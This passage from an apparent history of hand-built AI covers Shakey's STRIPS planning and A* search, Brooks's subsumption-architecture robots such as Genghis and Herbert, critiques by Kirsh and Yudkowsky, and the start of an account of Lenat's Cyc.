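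He tried to demonstrate this with a machine of 100 randomly connected valves called DAMS, for "dispersive and multistable system". It never worked as he had hoped. ashby.info's *Other Index 4* reproduces the index cards on which he summarised his notes about it. According to one, DAMS was too small to show the behaviour he was after. Another records that he returned to it in August 1956 after neglecting it since March 1953, and a later one reads "DAMS was built by an ignoramus". His theory specified what kind of machine should come after the homeostat, but not how to make one work. Ashby, who had resolved to accept only mathematics, noted on another card from the 1950s that the law of a system "far from the atomic level can be found only empirically".

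## Shakey: a robot planned in logic and made to work by hand

Shakey, a wheeled robot, combined a formal theory with a lot of improvised engineering. Staff at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, worked on it from 1966 to 1972. One program worked out Shakey's plans in formal logic, and the rest of the system had to carry them out in real rooms. According to *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), Charles Rosen, who inspired the project, wanted a test bed that would bring all the subfields of AI together in one system. The team finished one version in 1969 and another in 1971, with almost all the software replaced but the vehicle hardly changed.

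### Rooms made easy to see

Shakey was an electronics rack on wheels with a television camera, a rangefinder and "cat-whisker" touch sensors. A large computer controlled it by radio. To keep the mechanics simple, the team gave it no arm, so it could move things only by pushing them. The team also decided at the outset not to do much research on vision because they expected existing methods to be good enough, but Kuipers and colleagues recall that very few methods turned out to exist.

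The team therefore made the rooms easier to see (details reprinted in Nilsson, 1984, *Shakey the Robot*). The only objects were large blocks and wedges in plain red, grey or white. The team had first used black paint for contrast, but it reflected too little light for the rangefinder, so they switched to red, which looked dark to the camera but reflected enough. The floor tiles had no markings the camera could detect, evenly spaced ceiling lights removed most shadows, and a dark baseboard showed where each wall met the floor.

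The vision programs still relied on rules of thumb. *Research and Applications*, by Raphael, Duda and colleagues, describes how the 1971 version found a box. It erased everything above the line where the wall met the floor and divided the rest of the picture into regions. It then scored each region on a combination of size, shape, brightness and how low it was in the picture, and took the best-scoring one to be the floor. This method was sensible for a large, pale, unmarked floor, but it might well have failed on a patterned carpet.

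### Planning by proof

The first version planned much as McCarthy had hoped a program would, by deducing what to do from facts stated in logic. *A Mobile Automaton* (Nilsson, 1969) gives the example of pushing three objects together. The program had to prove that a situation exists in which all three are in the same place. One axiom stated that an object pushed to a place is at that place in the resulting situation. Another gave the first object's present position as (3, 5). The proof described the required situation as the result of pushing the second object to (3, 5) and then pushing the third there, so the description also served as the plan.

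A plan found this way comes with a guarantee. If the axioms are true, carrying it out must achieve the goal.

The proof also needs an axiom that an object stays where it is when the robot pushes a different one. Without it, the program cannot prove that the first object is still at (3, 5) after the second has moved. The proof needs similar axioms for everything else an action does not change, such as one that an open window stays open when the robot crosses the room. McCarthy and Hayes had named this the frame problem in 1969. With 20 kinds of action and 50 kinds of fact, a programmer might have to write nearly 1,000 such axioms, and after every step the program would have to reapply them to each fact it still needed.

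Raphael (1970), in *Research and Applications*, stressed that the difficulty was practical. He imagined a robot with 1,000 facts about its world, six sensible actions at any moment and a task that takes four actions. The robot might have to consider about 1,000 hypothetical worlds, and storing each one in full would take a million facts. If each action changes only three facts, storing only the changes takes about 3,000, but then the program must keep track of which original facts still hold.

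It is hard to keep track of which facts an action changes. Suppose box 2 is on top of box 1, and the program has deduced that box 2 is at position B because box 1 is there. When the robot pushes box 1 away, box 2 moves with it, so the deduced fact becomes false even though the description of the push never mentions box 2. Raphael called planning by proof "mathematically elegant" but found it extremely inefficient for all but trivial problems.

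### How STRIPS dealt with change

The replacement was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described in *STRIPS* while they were still writing the program. They kept a theorem prover for questions about a single situation, such as whether the goal is true or whether the robot can perform some action, but they handled change outside the logic. Each action has lists of preconditions, facts to delete and facts to add, and the program assumes that everything else stays the same. Nobody has to write axioms about what does not change, and the program spends no time reasoning with them.

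*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) works through a small example. The robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and door 1 joins the two rooms. The robot has two possible actions, and the goal is to have a box in room 1.

| Action | Preconditions | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through door *d* from room *r* to room *s* | Robot in *r*; *d* joins *r* and *s* | Robot's old room | Robot in *s* |
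| Push box *b* through door *d* from room *r* to room *s* | Robot and *b* in *r*; *d* joins *r* and *s* | Old rooms of robot and *b* | Robot and *b* in *s* |

STRIPS cannot prove the goal from the starting facts, so it searches for an action that would add what is missing. Pushing the box from room 2 to room 1 would achieve the goal, but the robot must be in room 2 to push it. STRIPS makes that a new goal and finds that going through door 1 would achieve it. The preconditions for going through the door are already true, so STRIPS deletes "robot in room 1" from its description of the world and adds "robot in room 2". The box's position does not change. The robot can now push the box, so STRIPS deletes both positions and adds that the robot and the box are in room 1. The goal is now true, and the plan is to go through the door and push the box back through it. Fikes and Nilsson took this method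 from Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver.

The convention that everything else stays the same is safe only if people write the lists correctly. Nilsson and Fikes knew that a deduced fact, such as one box being next to another, could become false when either box moved, so they had the program record which basic facts each deduced fact depended on. A similar mistake turned up when the team began storing plans for reuse, with variables replacing particular boxes and places. Given a stored plan for pushing two boxes to two places, STRIPS could choose the same box both times and conclude that it would be in both places at once. Fikes and colleagues called this an "embarrassment" and fixed it by making the program check whether the boxes were different.

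There was no precise account of when STRIPS reasons correctly until the logician Vladimir Lifschitz wrote *On the Semantics of STRIPS* in the mid-1980s. He pointed out that explanations of the lists had been informal and that small, harmless-looking changes to standard examples could make STRIPS prove false conclusions. Suppose someone adds to the box example the statement that some box is in room 2. Pushing the only box out deletes the fact that this particular box is in room 2, but not the statement that some box is, so STRIPS could go on planning as if a box were still there.

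Lifschitz's basic rule separates simple facts, such as where a named box is, from compound statements, such as "some box is in room 2" or "every door works in both directions". An action's lists must delete every simple fact that the action makes false and add only things that are true afterwards. A compound statement may appear in the description of the world only if it is true in every possible situation. He proved that if the lists follow this rule and the starting description is correct, every description STRIPS derives from it will also be correct. Researchers had used such lists for some fifteen years without this proof, so they did not need it to build planners, but they could have used it to check whether a set of lists was safe without waiting for a bad plan.

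### Why good plans failed

In the first version of Shakey, even a correct plan usually failed. Raphael (1972) explains in *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute* that a simple program turned each plan into a series of commands and never checked whether a step had worked. Some lower-level routines could recover from a bump by finding a new route, but nothing monitored the plan as a whole. A long plan had "virtually no chance of being successful", even if it was essentially right. According to lecture notes from Williams College, the causes included slipping wheels and measurement errors. If each step worked nine times in ten, a ten-step plan would succeed about one time in three.

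The proof guaranteed that a plan would work only if the axioms were true. One axiom stated that a pushed object arrives where the robot pushes it, which was sometimes false on a real floor.

The first version also kept separate descriptions of the world for its camera, its route-finder and its planner. These became inconsistent, and the small computer could not update them all at once. For the second version, the team bought a computer with about four and a half times the memory and used a single description. They arranged the software in layers. The lowest layer contained simple commands such as rolling forward, turning or taking a picture. The layer above contained intermediate actions, such as going through a door, which the programmers wrote by hand as tables of conditions and actions. Kuipers and colleagues reproduce the table for doors, which is given below in plain English.

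| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| In front of the door, and it is open | Go through |
| Near the door, and it is open | Line up with it |
| Near the door, but its state is unknown | Take a picture of it |
| The door is closed | Give up |
| None of the above | Drive to a point near the door |

The program goes down the table to the first true condition, carries out its action and starts again from the top. If the robot comes out of a turn crooked, the next pass lines it up again. The programmer only has to give a useful action for wherever the robot ends up, without foreseeing what might go wrong. To prevent endless repetition, the program normally allows three attempts at any one line before it abandons the table.

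Another loop corrected errors in the robot's position, which accumulated because the robot worked out where it was from the turning of its wheels. After every movement the program increased its estimate of the possible error, and when the estimate passed a limit, it photographed a corner or a door frame and corrected the position. The dark baseboards also helped with this correction.

STRIPS could therefore treat going through a door as a single step with a definite result, since the loops below it hid slips and retries. Much of the work done by hand on Shakey went into making the planner's simple assumptions nearly true.

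A program called PLANEX dealt with failures too large for the tables to repair. For each step of a plan, it had a list of the facts that had to be true for the plan to work from that step on. After every action, PLANEX stopped if the goal was already true. Otherwise, it worked backward from the last step until it found one the robot could go straight to. In the box example, a robot that was already in room 2 would skip the first step. If the robot lost the box in the doorway and came back to room 1 alone, it would go and fetch the box. When no step fitted the situation, STRIPS made a new plan.

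PLANEX could also assign different rooms or boxes to the variables in a plan. Fikes and colleagues report a run in which the robot was going through a second room to a third when it found a box blocking the door. PLANEX reused the plan with different rooms and sent the robot round through a fourth.

Planning remained slow. STRIPS took about two minutes to find a four-step plan for pushing two boxes together and leaving the room, and over twelve minutes to find a seven-step plan for another problem. When it could use stored plans as single steps, it solved the second problem in three minutes. It also found an eleven-step plan that it could not find without them.

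Raphael counted checking and repair among the problems that researchers had overlooked while they worked on vision and planning separately. After the robot exposed this gap, the team began to theorise about it. Munson's *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* (1971) set out a formal scheme for both making and executing plans. This is good evidence for Brooks's later claim that people discover some problems only by building a complete robot, and equally good evidence that a builder may then want a theory.

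### A* and the search for lines

The best-known theory from the project is about finding routes. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael devised an algorithm called A* to plan the robot's journeys and proved two theorems about it, at a time when there were few theorems about heuristic search.

A* adds the distance travelled to each waypoint to an estimate of the distance left, and always continues from the waypoint with the lowest total. Suppose the robot can go from its starting point to any of three waypoints, with distances in metres.

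| Waypoint | Distance from start | Straight line to goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 13 |

A* tries A first. An obstacle stands between A and the goal, so the distance from A to the goal is 8 metres and the whole route is 12. A* then tries B, because a route through B might be only 11 metres. The way from B is clear, so the route is exactly 11 metres and A* stops. It never explores beyond C, since no route through C can be shorter than 13 metres.

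The first proof shows that A* always finds a shortest route if one exists, provided the estimates are never too high. Straight-line distances meet this condition because no route can be shorter. If the estimate of B's remaining distance had been 10 metres, B's total would have been 13 and A* would have returned the 12-metre route. The second proof shows that if the estimates are also consistent with one another, no algorithm that is sure to find a shortest route from the same information can explore fewer waypoints, apart from differences in how it breaks ties.

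Leading journals rejected the paper. In the article by Kuipers and colleagues, Hart suspects that editors sent it to mathematicians, who were unimpressed because the proofs covered only finite networks. A mathematician might see no real difference between ten waypoints and ten trillion, but the difference matters to anyone who has to run the search on a computer. An engineering journal published the paper in 1968. Most map programs that find routes now use a variant of A*.

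Route planning in the first version of Shakey depended partly on a number that someone had to choose, because no theorem supplied it. The robot's map included floor it had not yet seen, and Nilsson describes a multiplier for distances across that floor. If the multiplier was 2, three metres of unknown floor counted as six, so the robot would prefer a somewhat longer route across floor it knew to be clear.

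The second version used a different method to find routes within a room. According to the Williams College notes, this was A*, but Raphael and colleagues describe a search for the route with the fewest straight stretches, which was not necessarily the shortest. This saved computing time, and it also saved driving time because the robot had to stop, turn and check its position at every corner.

The team's other lasting piece of mathematics came from the vision work they had hoped to avoid. To find straight edges in a picture, a program can have every dot vote for all the lines that could pass through it and pick the lines with the most votes. Paul Hough had patented a version of this that in effect described each line by its slope, but a vertical line has an infinite slope. Hart noticed that he could instead describe a line by an angle, θ, and its distance from a fixed point, ρ. A dot at (*x*,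 *y*) then votes for every pair (θ, ρ) that satisfies ρ = *x* cos θ + *y* sin θ. The dots (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 5) lie on a vertical line, and at θ = 0 all three give ρ = 2, so that line gets three votes.

Hart took this description from integral geometry, a branch of nineteenth-century mathematics whose inventors used it for theoretical reasons. He and Richard Duda extended the method to curves, and cars now use it to detect lane markings. The mathematics was much older than the robot, but somebody had to be stuck on a practical problem before noticing that it was useful.

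### How hard planning can be

Researchers wrote many planners after STRIPS, and most were complicated and poorly defined. In *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1987), David Chapman, a graduate student at MIT, reduced them to a simple algorithm called TWEAK. He proved that its plans are always correct and that it finds a plan whenever one exists. He also proved some discouraging results about planning in general.

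Planning becomes difficult when a goal has several parts. If the robot must fetch a box and also leave the door shut, shutting the door first prevents it from fetching the box. A planner must therefore check that each fact a step needs will still be true when the robot reaches that step. Chapman showed that a program can do this fairly quickly even when the order of some steps is undecided, but only if every action has fixed lists of the facts it adds and deletes, as in STRIPS.

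Fixed lists of effects cannot describe pushing a box that carries along whatever is on top of it. Chapman proved that once an action's effects can depend on the situation, the check becomes NP-hard, and nobody had a method for NP-hard problems that stays fast as they grow. He also showed that planning problems can simulate any computer program, so deciding whether a plan exists can require deciding whether a program will ever stop. No general procedure can do that, which is also why AIXI cannot be computed.

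These results encouraged people who already wanted robots to react to what they sensed instead of planning ahead. Chapman was one of these people, and he and Philip Agre wrote Pengi, a program that played an arcade game without making plans. Meanwhile, Brooks was building layered robots that had no central planner.

Chapman's theorems did not show that planning was hopeless for a robot like Shakey, and robot builders who thought his theory ruled out all planning read too much into it. The result about programs that never stop depends on unlimited memory, whereas a robot and three boxes can be arranged in seven rooms in only 7⁴, or 2,401, ways, if all that matters is which room each is in. A program could search them all. With twenty boxes there are more than 10¹⁷ arrangements, so time becomes a serious obstacle, but NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and a particular problem may be much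 easier. Kuipers and colleagues report that most modern planners still use STRIPS-style rules, and that one such planner schedules production at an Australian brewery. Chapman's theory was most useful in identifying what makes planning hard.

### Two readings of Shakey

Brooks discussed Shakey in *Intelligence Without Reason* as one of several early robots that sensed the world, built a model of it, planned inside the model and then acted. He noted that their makers had prepared the surroundings, which mostly stayed still. In his view, the makers assumed they could solve this simpler case first and deal with changing surroundings later, but nobody ever extended these robots in that way.

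The painted blocks and plain floors support what he wrote about the surroundings. He was less fair to the second version if he meant that its planner could ignore the real world. Shakey's builders had already found that a plan was of little use unless the robot could also react. The door table and PLANEX both chose the next action based on the current situation, and in the 1990s Nilsson developed the tables into a method that checks its conditions continuously.

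Shakey's makers do not claim it was a complete success. Hart writes that its overall abilities fell short of the original aims, and Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, doubts that it travelled a kilometre in total. The makers value it for showing that one machine could perceive, plan and act, and for the methods that others took from it. Feigenbaum also describes a large humanoid robot that a Japanese company showed him in 1993. It walked smoothly and could climb stairs, but it had no goals and solved no problems, and he thought the company had ignored what SRI had learned twenty years earlier.

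Neither side can settle whether a robot like Shakey could have coped with people walking about and moving the furniture. The project ended in 1972, after the second version had run for only about a year, because its military funders had turned to other kinds of AI.

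## Rodney Brooks's robots: behaviour built up in layers

Brooks's group at MIT designed its robots for conditions that Shakey never faced. The robots had to keep working while visitors and cleaners walked past, after someone had moved the furniture or changed the lighting, and as their sensors drifted out of calibration. They had no central planner and no single description of their surroundings. Brooks programmed them with the subsumption architecture, a design in which layers of simple behaviours run in parallel and newer layers can override older ones.

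### How the layers work

The basic component is a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state in response to events. Brooks added timers, as well as registers that each hold a small number. A message arriving on a wire replaces the number in a register. The machine can change state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. It can also do a simple calculation on its registers and send the result down another wire.

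A programmer adds a layer by attaching new machines to the wires of the old ones. A message from a new machine can inhibit a wire, which blocks it for a short time, or suppress it, which also replaces the wire's usual message with the new one. The machine at the other end responds to the replacement as it would to the usual message. On most of the robots, a block lasted two clock ticks of 0.04 seconds each. A new machine therefore has to keep sending messages to stay in control, and if it fails, the old layer takes over again within about a tenth of a second.

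*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes the first robot, Allen, as having three layers. The "avoid" layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from whatever had caused it, and the push weakened with the square of the distance. If one wall was a metre to the left and another was two metres to the right, the left wall's push was four times as strong, so Allen moved right. A separate reflex stopped it if something was directly ahead. With only the "avoid" layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurried away.

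The "wander" layer picked a random direction about every ten seconds, added the pushes from obstacles, and replaced the avoid layer's own command with the result. The stopping reflex worked as before. The "explore" layer used sonar to pick a distant place and replaced the random direction with a heading towards it. The pushes still applied, so Allen swerved around obstacles and strayed from the heading. The explore layer got no signal about these swerves, so it used the turning of the wheels to work out where Allen had gone, and corrected the heading.

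### Fifty-seven machines that walk

Genghis was a six-legged robot that weighed about a kilogram. *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes how Brooks built Genghis's network of 57 state machines in stages, with a working robot at the end of each stage.

| Stage | Machines added | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 12 | 12 | Holds the legs in position |
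| Simple walking | 20 | 32 | Walks, but pitches and rolls on rough ground |
| Force balancing | 12 | 44 | Eases off a leg that meets too much force |
| Leg lifting | 6 | 50 | Lifts a leg higher after it has hit something |
| Whiskers | 2 | 52 | Lifts the front legs higher before they hit something |
| Pitch control | 2 | 54 | Limits force balancing on a steep tilt |
| Prowling | 2 | 56 | Walks only when something warm moves nearby |
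| Steering | 1 | 57 | Turns towards the movement |

Each leg has one motor that swings it forward and back and another that raises it. In simple walking, three reflexes control each leg. Whenever the leg is up, one reflex lowers it and another swings it forward. The third raises the leg when a trigger message arrives. Two more machines coordinate all six legs. One sends the triggers in sequence. The other adds up the six swing angles, counting forward as positive, and sends every leg the same small correction until the total is zero.

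Suppose the triggers raise three legs, and each swings forward 15 degrees. The leg angles now total 45 degrees, so the coordinating machine sends messages to swing back. The raised legs' own reflexes suppress these messages, but the three legs on the ground swing back to −15 degrees each, which pushes the body forward. No message in the network is a command to move the body. Brooks changed the gait by replacing only the machine that sends the triggers.

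Brooks tested Genghis on a flat surface with one obstacle 5 centimetres high. Force balancing reduced the variation in the robot's pitch by 35%, but it made steep tilts worse. When Genghis tilted steeply, the legs at one end carried more weight, so the force-balancing machines lifted them slightly and the robot sagged further. The two pitch-control machines inhibited this response, which increased the reduction to 47%.

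Brooks could measure what each stage added by switching off the machines from later stages, much as in the ablation studies that Rahimi has since recommended. His figures come from 12 seconds of walking over a single obstacle, so they are weak evidence of how the robot handles rough ground in general. With all 57 machines running, Genghis could also follow a person who walked slowly.

### Herbert, Toto and Attila

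Herbert's task was to wander around offices, find an empty drink can, pick it up and bring it back. Jonathan Connell, who programmed it, allowed no messages between its behaviours and no memory longer than three seconds. The part of the program that looked for cans drove the robot until its arm was lined up with one. The arm's behaviours started when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped. The hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can from a person.

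Herbert used rules to get home, such as turning left after going south through a door. It followed one set of rules when its fingers were apart and another when they were holding a can. It had no plan or map, though people who watched it thought it was planning a path.

Connell tested the parts of this task much more than the whole. Brooks reports tens of trials of finding cans, more than a hundred of picking them up and many hours of navigation, but only one final run in which Herbert did everything together. The robot's computer chips worked loose in their sockets at least every 15 minutes on average, which is a reasonable excuse for so few complete runs. Still, the group had warned against testing parts in isolation, and it provided little evidence about the complete task.

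Maja Matarić programmed Toto to make maps. As the robot followed walls and corridors, a layer of detectors picked out landmarks. Each new landmark activated an unused group of state machines, which then represented that place and linked itself to the groups for neighbouring places. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, a signal spread from the destination's group through the links, adding up the distance, and the group for Toto's present position received the direction of the shortest route. If Toto went off course, the group for its new position supplied a new direction, so no part of the program had to store a whole route.

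Matarić improved the map by adding more machines. Some predicted the next landmark, which let Toto find its place again after getting lost. Others used the compass to keep a rough estimate of Toto's position, which helped it tell similar places apart.

Attila was meant to test whether the method would work on a much more complicated body. It had 23 motors and more than 150 sensors, compared with 12 motors and 20 sensors on Genghis. It was also a prototype for planetary exploration. In *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*, Brooks and Flynn (1989) had proposed sending many cheap robots weighing one or two kilograms instead of one expensive machine. The group expected Attila to walk for about 30 minutes on its batteries and then recharge from solar cells for four and a half hours.

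Cynthia Ferrell later programmed Attila's near-twin, Hannibal, to walk over rough ground and to keep going when some of its sensors failed. The method therefore worked with more sensors, but only for walking.

### What Brooks meant by "without representation"

Brooks rejected a central description of the world in symbols and explicit goals stored inside the machine, but he accepted partial models that served particular behaviours, such as Toto's map. Even Allen's avoid layer represented obstacles, as forces pushing the robot away. People often say that Brooks rejected all representation, and the title of his best-known paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, encouraged this reading. In 1991 he called the criticism invalid.

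Brooks favoured representations that depend on what an object is doing to the robot. Pengi, the game-playing program by Agre and Chapman, represented "the bee that is chasing me now" rather than keeping track of a particular bee by name. Two minutes later that might be a different bee, but the difference does not matter for running away.

This was still a radical position. Other researchers were building hybrids that put a planner on top of reactive layers. Some people suspected that Brooks privately thought a hybrid was necessary, but he denied it. He expected that hybrids would only postpone the problems of planning, and that his own approach could be extended to human intelligence.

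### What Brooks admitted

In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, which compared robotics to chemistry, Brooks listed the theory he thought the field needed. For single behaviours he wanted "convergence", a demonstration or proof that a robot will succeed at its task if it starts in stated conditions and in surroundings of a stated kind. His examples included following a wall and approaching a power socket by sight. For the socket task, a designer could define success as keeping the socket in every camera frame, with an image that never shrinks and always exceeds a steadily rising minimum size.

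Brooks wanted to know how a designer could ensure that a robot with many behaviours does not switch rapidly between incompatible actions, acts on what matters at the time, and eventually gets the job done. There was no theoretical way to work out whether fixed or changing priorities would achieve this better.

Brooks then named two problems with every existing scheme for combining behaviours, including his own. "We do not know how well they will scale," he wrote. He also had no way to analyse in advance what conflicts might arise between behaviours, such as the one between force balancing and a steep tilt on Genghis. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* he listed combining more than about a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem. A dozen behaviours form 66 pairs that might conflict, and two dozen form 276, not counting conflicts among three or more.

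Brooks regretted having no theorem showing that his schemes could do anything he might want, even in principle. A year later he remarked in passing that his model was Turing equivalent, which would mean it could compute whatever an ordinary computer can. Turing equivalence would not have helped much, because it implies that a suitable network exists but not that anyone can find it.

Ashby could calculate that a large homeostat would never settle in practice. Herbert's behaviours, which influenced each other mainly through the robot's movements, were close to the partly independent parts that Ashby recommended, but Brooks had no comparable calculation to show how many behaviours he could add. He compared himself to programmers who use rules of thumb to cut down a search, and wrote that both he and they were relying on "expectations without hard proofs".

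### Kirsh and the tea tray

David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, admired the robots but doubted that their methods would extend to most human activity. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), he credited Brooks with the insight that a designer can often replace representation with control. A creature that looks in the right place at the right time can get the information it needs from the world instead of storing it.

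Purely reactive behaviour works for a jigsaw puzzle because a player can see whether a piece fits, and a correct piece never gets in the way of another, so there is no need to think ahead. A person making tea for guests, however, has to know how many are coming, whether there are enough cups, and whether the loaded tray will stay stable on the way to the parlour, none of which can be seen while pouring the water. Kirsh concluded that purely reactive behaviour succeeds only where present cues are enough to pick an action that will have no irreversible bad effects later.

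He gave other examples of what concepts make possible. Someone who hears that a friend has broken both legs will expect to see them on crutches, and can recognise them from a distance. A robot that finds drink cans by a streak of red and a shiny circle has learned nothing that helps it pick up a coffee cup. A household robot that chooses food by whichever need is strongest would take an unpleasant breakfast over a voucher for an excellent lunch.

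Kirsh wrote the paper in 1987 and revised it in early 1988, before Toto existed. Toto could anticipate the next landmark and recognise places it had approached along different paths, which Kirsh thought would be hard without more general representations. This answers part of his case, but Toto could not take advice or count guests. Brooks's answer for such abilities was that thought would emerge as robots coped with more complicated worlds, without anyone having to program it in, but he did not explain how this would happen.

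The language models of 2026 can take advice and work out what a tea party needs. They learned to do this from human text, not from layers of reflexes, which supports Kirsh's view that conceptual abilities would need more than such layers. But Kirsh also thought that designers sometimes need an adequate theory of the task to build robots in a principled way, and the makers of language models wrote no theory of tea parties, or of most other things the models can discuss. Kirsh's definition of concepts allows for this, since he accepted that a system might have concepts without containing any identifiable symbols.

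### Yudkowsky and the nonapples

Another objection, from Yudkowsky's *Selling Nonapples* (2008), was that the subsumption architecture mainly specifies what to leave out: central models, planning, and synchrony between modules. He compared it to a business plan to sell "nonapples", which leaves the shopkeeper with no idea what to stock. Synchrony, for example, is one way to stop processes from interfering with each other, so a programmer who gives it up has to find another way.

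His contrasting example was the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, who wrote a programming language in which variables can hold probability distributions and the programmer can leave gaps for the robot to fill by training. Thrun used it to program a robot that delivered mail along corridors, with 137 lines of code and less than two hours of training. He estimated that comparable systems usually took at least a hundred times as much code. In 2005 Thrun's team won a 212-kilometre desert race for driverless cars. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Thrun said the key was a common way to represent the uncertainty of many sensors.

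For example, suppose one sensor puts a rock 20 metres away with a typical error of 1 metre, and another puts it 23 metres away with a typical error of 2 metres. If the errors are independent, then under probability theory each reading's weight is one divided by the square of its typical error, so the first counts four times as much as the second. The combined estimate is 20.6 metres, with a typical error of about 0.9 metres, smaller than that of either sensor alone. A robot that gives one sensor fixed priority discards the other reading. Brooks himself had listed combining different sensors, where a task really needs it, as a problem he had yet to solve.

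Readers replied that the architecture worked. One had asked a researcher who ran a champion German robot soccer team, and reported that all the top teams used it because it was the simplest way to program many things. Yudkowsky said this did not match what he had heard, and he would treat his view as unsettled. Another reader pointed out that Thrun's team had not mentioned his language in its paper on the race. Yudkowsky answered the argument that working robots prove the architecture is real by saying that almost any idea in AI can be made to work on a few examples, and that problems start when someone has to scale it up.

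The "nonapples" label is partly unfair to Brooks, because his method has definite rules for suppression and requires each layer to work before the next is added. These rules helped him build Genghis, but they do not help a programmer decide which behaviours to write. Brooks later described his robots as "patch upon patch upon kludge" (quoted in a 2020 history also titled *Intelligence without Representation*).

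### Attempts at a formal account

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, who worked at SRI after Shakey's time, came closest to the proofs Brooks wanted. They defined what a machine's internal state means from the designer's point of view. Under their definition, a state carries the information that something is true if it is true whenever the machine is in that state.

Suppose a circuit in a robot turns a bit on when the robot's bumper closes, and turns it off once the robot has backed half a metre away in a straight line. If the bumper closes only on contact and obstacles stay still, the designer can prove that whenever the bit is on, there is an obstacle within half a metre. The robot contains only the bit and does not have to reason about obstacles. As with Shakey's plans, the guarantee fails if the assumptions are false, for example if the obstacle moves.

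Kaelbling applied the idea by writing programming languages that turned such descriptions into circuits. She used them on Flakey, Shakey's successor at SRI. One of the languages took goals as input and worked out fixed priorities before the robot ran. Brooks credited it with making explicit the choice between behaviours, which his own early language had left implicit in the wiring. His group still wrote its own new language, without the proofs.

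Ian Horswill, a student in Brooks's laboratory, asked why simple robots work as well as they do. His robot Polly gave visitors tours of the laboratory and steered by looking for patches of the camera image that did not look like plain carpet. When a camera points horizontally above a flat floor, a spot two metres away appears twice as far below the horizon in the image as a spot four metres away. So in each column of the image, the lowest patch that is not carpet marks the nearest obstacle, and the higher that patch is, the more room the robot has in that direction.

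Horswill showed that this shortcut ranks directions by free space just as a full three-dimensional model would, provided that the floor is flat, obstacles rest on it, and the carpet has no visible pattern. He also identified where Polly will fail: it will treat a patch of sunlight as an obstacle, and it may misjudge a table whose top extends beyond its legs. Shakey's team had changed their rooms to make them easier for the robot to see, and Horswill worked out which features of an ordinary building already made seeing easier. He did much of this analysis after Polly was working, so it is mainly an explanation after the fact, but a builder could use it to decide whether Polly would work in another building.

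Randall Beer, a computer scientist at Case Western Reserve University, followed Ashby in treating an agent and its surroundings as a single system of equations, in which each changes the other. He used simulated evolution to produce small neural networks that made a simulated insect walk, then analysed how they worked. In some, the network on its own settled into a steady state. As the leg moved, signals from it kept shifting that steady state, so the network never reached it and the leg kept stepping. The walking was a property of the network and leg together, which made precise what Brooks had said informally about robots and their environments. However, Beer's method was practical only for very small networks, and few robot builders used it to design anything.

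In 2015 Damian Lyons, Ronald Arkin and colleagues published something like Brooks's convergence proofs, a way to check whether a behaviour-based robot would complete a mission to a required standard. It needs a model of the surroundings and of the uncertainty in the robot's sensors and movements, and it produces a probability instead of a certainty. By then people had been building working robots of this kind for thirty years without a formal account, but they had little basis for promising how a new combination of behaviours would perform.

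### Cog, vacuum cleaners and humanoids

In 1993 Brooks's group moved on from insect-like robots and began work on Cog, a robot with a human-like head, arms and torso but no legs. They hoped it would become a general-purpose robot and help to explain human thought. Brooks, Ferrell and colleagues (1998) based the project on four features of human beings: development over time, social interaction, having a body, and the integration of many senses and skills.

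Cog learned to reach towards things it saw, and it could turn a crank, play with a Slinky and imitate a nod. These were mostly separate demonstrations, and the project ended in the early 2000s without producing a general-purpose robot. *Humanoid Robots*, an article Brooks wrote with colleagues including Adams and Breazeal, acknowledged that robots in general were still far less intelligent and flexible than those in fiction.

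The approach did better in a narrower job, vacuuming floors. In 1990 Brooks co-founded iRobot with Colin Angle, who had helped build Genghis, and Helen Greiner. Its Roomba vacuum cleaner, launched in 2002, chose between behaviours such as spiralling, bouncing off furniture and following walls, and had no map. Yudkowsky wrote in *Selling Nonapples* that few commercial systems used the subsumption architecture because it was nearly impossible to program, but he named the Roomba as one that had made money. From 2015, however, iRobot sold models that used a camera to build a map of the home so they could clean it systematically.

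Brooks has remained critical of whatever approach was most popular. In 2017 he complained that many machine-learning papers either proved a small variation of a technique optimal under some narrow definition or applied a familiar technique to a new problem. He thought few of the researchers cared how their work fitted into a larger picture of intelligence. In 2019 he answered Sutton's essay with "A Better Lesson". He argued that successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved into the design of the networks. For example, people had built into image-recognition networks the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it is in the picture.

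His robots rarely come up in the current debate about language models. New Savanna's *How come no one mentions Rodney Brooks in the LLM debates?* (2026) says its writer had not once seen the subsumption architecture mentioned there. Brooks argued in a September 2025 essay that humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands well from videos of people at work, because people depend heavily on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and there is no established way to record what they sense. He wrote that networks for speech and images had benefited from decades of work on capturing and preparing those signals, and that nothing comparable existed for touch. He expected that in fifteen years many of the machines sold as humanoids would have wheels instead of feet and grippers instead of fingers.

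## Whether hand-building can reach general intelligence

Brooks hoped to work up to human intelligence from the level of insects. Two other hand-built systems of the 1980s aimed at general intelligence from the start. Cyc is an enormous store of everyday knowledge written in logic, and Soar is a program that applies one way of solving problems to every task. People have worked on both for about forty years, long enough to see whether such systems keep getting broader as their makers add to them.

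### Why Lenat wanted common sense

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 because two of his earlier programs had stopped producing interesting results. One was AM, his 1976 thesis project, which he gave 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. One rule was that if a concept has very few examples, a slightly looser version may be worth examining. AM arrived at prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, though it was Lenat who recognised and named them. After that it produced little but trivial arithmetic.

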